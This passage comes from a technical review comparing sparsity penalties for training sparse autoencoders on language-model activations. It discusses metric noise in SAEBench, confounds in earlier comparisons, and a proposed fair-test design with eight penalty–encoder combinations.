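These thresholds cover only the noise in evaluating a finished SAE. To include the noise from training, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. On several metrics, including single-latent probing and common versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant won with each seed. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 metrics. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were forms of sparse probing on the larger set of datasets, and one was RAVEL's combined score.

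SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training progressed. On synthetic data, SCR with 10 latents deleted ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

This weakens the case against L1 but does not eliminate it. L1 came last on five *SAEBench* metrics, including SCR and TPP. Excluding those two leaves loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL, although Chanin did not audit absorption. L1's one clear win, in single-latent probing, is also on a noisy metric.

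### Common confounds

Many studies change several other things along with the penalty, as Anthropic did in its January 2025 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its August 2024 comparison instead applied each paper's main change to Anthropic's existing settings. This isolates the effect of each change better, but the existing settings may suit an old penalty better than a new one.

Methods can share the same settings without being equally well tuned. *SAEBench* uses the same learning rate for every SAE and raises the sparsity penalty over the first 5,000 steps, about 2% of training. Anthropic raised the penalty more slowly for L1, and much more slowly for tanh, so a shared schedule may suit some methods better than others. A comparison is also less fair when one method gets more tuning than another, as in the Othello study, which had a single L1 baseline.

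Training each SAE several times takes a lot of compute, so many studies use only one seed. *SAEBench* covers seven types of SAE, three widths, six levels of L0 and two language models, which makes 252 combinations. It describes its collection as "over 200" SAEs, so few of them are likely to be repeats. Testing at several levels of L0 partly makes up for this, because a method is unlikely to win at all six by luck.

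Penalties may rank differently on small language models than on larger ones. In *SAEBench*, reconstruction results were similar for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but results on tests based on known concepts were not. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions, spelling and similar concepts less clearly, which leaves less for any SAE to find.

Using SAEs from other projects as baselines saves computing time, but they may have been trained with different data, code and settings. Farrell used one as the L1 baseline. *Aligned Training* trained its own baselines for its main experiments on 50 million tokens, but compared its longer runs with published *SAEBench* SAEs. Its p-annealing experiment, which used three seeds for each version, is a better example of how to compare penalties.

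### A design for a fair test

A fair test would separate the penalty from the encoder and give every combination the same chance to do well:

1. Train L1, p-annealing, tanh and L0 on both a ReLU and a JumpReLU encoder, which makes eight combinations. (With a ReLU encoder, L0 needs a smooth count of active latents, like the one in the Rational Sparse Autoencoder.) Weight every penalty other than L0 by decoder norm, and send gradients to the same parameters in every JumpReLU SAE.
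2. Use the same data, width, training length, starting weights and remedy for dead latents. Give each combination the same number of trial runs to choose its learning rate and penalty schedule, and select the settings on separate data.
3. Adjust $\lambda$ automatically to reach four levels of L0, including one well above 100 for language models. Train five seeds at each level.
4. Start with synthetic data, and rank the methods by MCC and F1. Include versions in which activation sizes vary widely, since that is where L1 did best.
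5. Repeat the test on at least two language models. Report reconstruction, the change in activations after refinement, the shares of dead and dense latents, and sparse probing on the larger set of datasets. Give auto-interpretability scores both as plain averages and weighted by frequency.
6. Threshold the finished L1 SAEs and refit the sizes of their activations, then compare them again at matched L0. Any advantage of the other penalties that remains must come from better directions or a better choice of active latents.

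If L1 with JumpReLU did as well as L0 with JumpReLU, most of the gains over standard SAEs would come from the encoder. If L0 did better with both encoders, the penalty would matter regardless of the encoder. Testing the eight combinations at four levels of L0 with five seeds requires 160 SAEs for each dataset or language model. *SynthSAEBench* takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one H100 GPU, so one version of the synthetic test would take about two days, plus tuning time.
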